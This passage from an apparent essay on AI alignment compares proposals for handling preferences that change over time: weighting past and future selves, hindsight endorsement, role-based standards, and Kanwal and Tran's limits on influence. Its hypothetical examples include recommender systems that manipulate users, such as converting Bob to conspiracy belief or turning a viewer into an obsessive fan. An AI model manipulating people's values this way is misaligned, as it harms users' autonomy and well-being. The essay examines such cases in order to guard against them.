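$$10w - 100(1-w) > -100w + 100(1-w)$$

which is true when $w$ is above about 65%. If a converted Bob's points are worth only half as much as the original Bob's, the threshold falls to 48%. The answer therefore depends on how to compare utilities between selves, a problem to which Pettigrew devotes a chapter. Carroll and colleagues also worry that people who reconsider the weights at each decision could end up with inconsistent plans. An AI assistant adds a further difficulty, because it can create the future self whose preferences it then counts.

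L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that change what a person values, such as becoming a parent. Paul argues that people have no rational basis for choosing whether to have such experiences, partly because they cannot know beforehand what the new life would be worth to them. An assistant with perfect forecasts would know this, but it would still have to choose between the values a person has before becoming a parent and those they would have afterwards.

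Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. A converted Bob would approve of his conversion, so a system that can manipulate people could pass this test too easily. Pettigrew gives an example in which hindsight misleads without manipulation. Deborah is deciding whether to become pregnant now or in three months. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty, but in three months there would be no risk. If she goes ahead now, she will probably love that child so much that she will be glad she did not wait. Her gladness would be sincere, but it seems a poor reason not to wait.

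Pettigrew later suggested that people should agree, both before and after a nudge, that it is beneficial. This requirement protects Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired. ParetoUD extends the idea to policies with many steps.

Another approach is to ask what a person wants to want. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would make him value it less. An assistant that encouraged him to see her would act against some of his present preferences, but with his approval. The same test could separate Diana from Bob if Diana, while on the couch, wishes she felt like exercising and Bob has no wish to become a believer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions rate actions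 and not changes from one reward function to another.

But a person's wishes about what to want can also change. After converting, Bob may be pleased to be a believer and want to remain one, so a designer who relies on such wishes has to decide whether to use the ones from before or after the change.

### Serving a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, because people derive them from deeper values and reasons. They consider some changes in preference fairly easy to handle. If someone's preferences depend on a mistaken belief, the assistant can aim for what that person would want if better informed. But people's values also drift, or change because they take up a new way of life. The new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones, so this method cannot choose between them. They also object to treating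 a person as a series of separate selves, because doing so ignores the practical unity of a life.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows what the person wants. It leaves hard choices to the person but helps them understand the options, and it recognizes that someone's values can matter more than their immediate request. It also lets those values develop without manipulating them or holding them in place. On this view, companies already train chatbots on such standards, because they ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it suits the annotators' own tastes.

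This proposal can treat Bob and Diana differently, because a personal trainer's job includes pushing tired clients, at least if they signed up for it, while turning users into conspiracy theorists is not part of a recommender's job. When the woman asks for fast food, a good assistant might remind her of the rule, ask whether she has changed her mind, and respect her answer.

The weakness is that the ideal assumes an answer to the original question. A good assistant lets values change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive criteria for which ways those are. They think society will have to agree on the criteria. People who disagree about whether to nudge Diana will probably also disagree about whether a good trainer would do it. Still, people may find it easier to agree on standards for a role than on weights for past and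 future selves, since most people would object to an assistant that lies or flatters.

### Limits on how preferences may develop

Kanwal and Tran believe AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence. Their model resembles the dynamic reward process, but it separates a person's beliefs from their preferences. It also divides preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and general values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits.

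| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers stays below a set level |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person has little wish that things had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay fairly close to where a baseline policy would have left them, and do not move too fast |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect the person's preferences do not grow |
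| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

Epistemic integrity would rule out feeding Bob false conspiracy theories but allow honest encouragement for Diana. It is less useful when a system changes someone without deceiving them. Suppose a feed uses only accurate information to turn a casual football viewer into a fan who neglects his friends. He is no more mistaken about the facts than before, and if he now cares much more about football than about his friends, his preferences may not conflict much either.

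Reflective endorsement might not stop the feed because, like final reward, it relies on the person's preferences at the end. The more thoroughly the feed converts him, the more easily the feed passes the test. Kanwal and Tran mention that the test could cover a period instead of only the final moment, but a period that begins after the conversion would give the same result.

The limit on influence depends on how far preferences move, not on whether the change is good. A limit strict enough to stop the feed could also stop a good teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a different baseline for education, such as what a human tutor would do, but they don't specify how large the limits should be. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for some people. If someone is already addicted to gambling, a system that kept their preferences close to what they would have been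 without it would help preserve the addiction.
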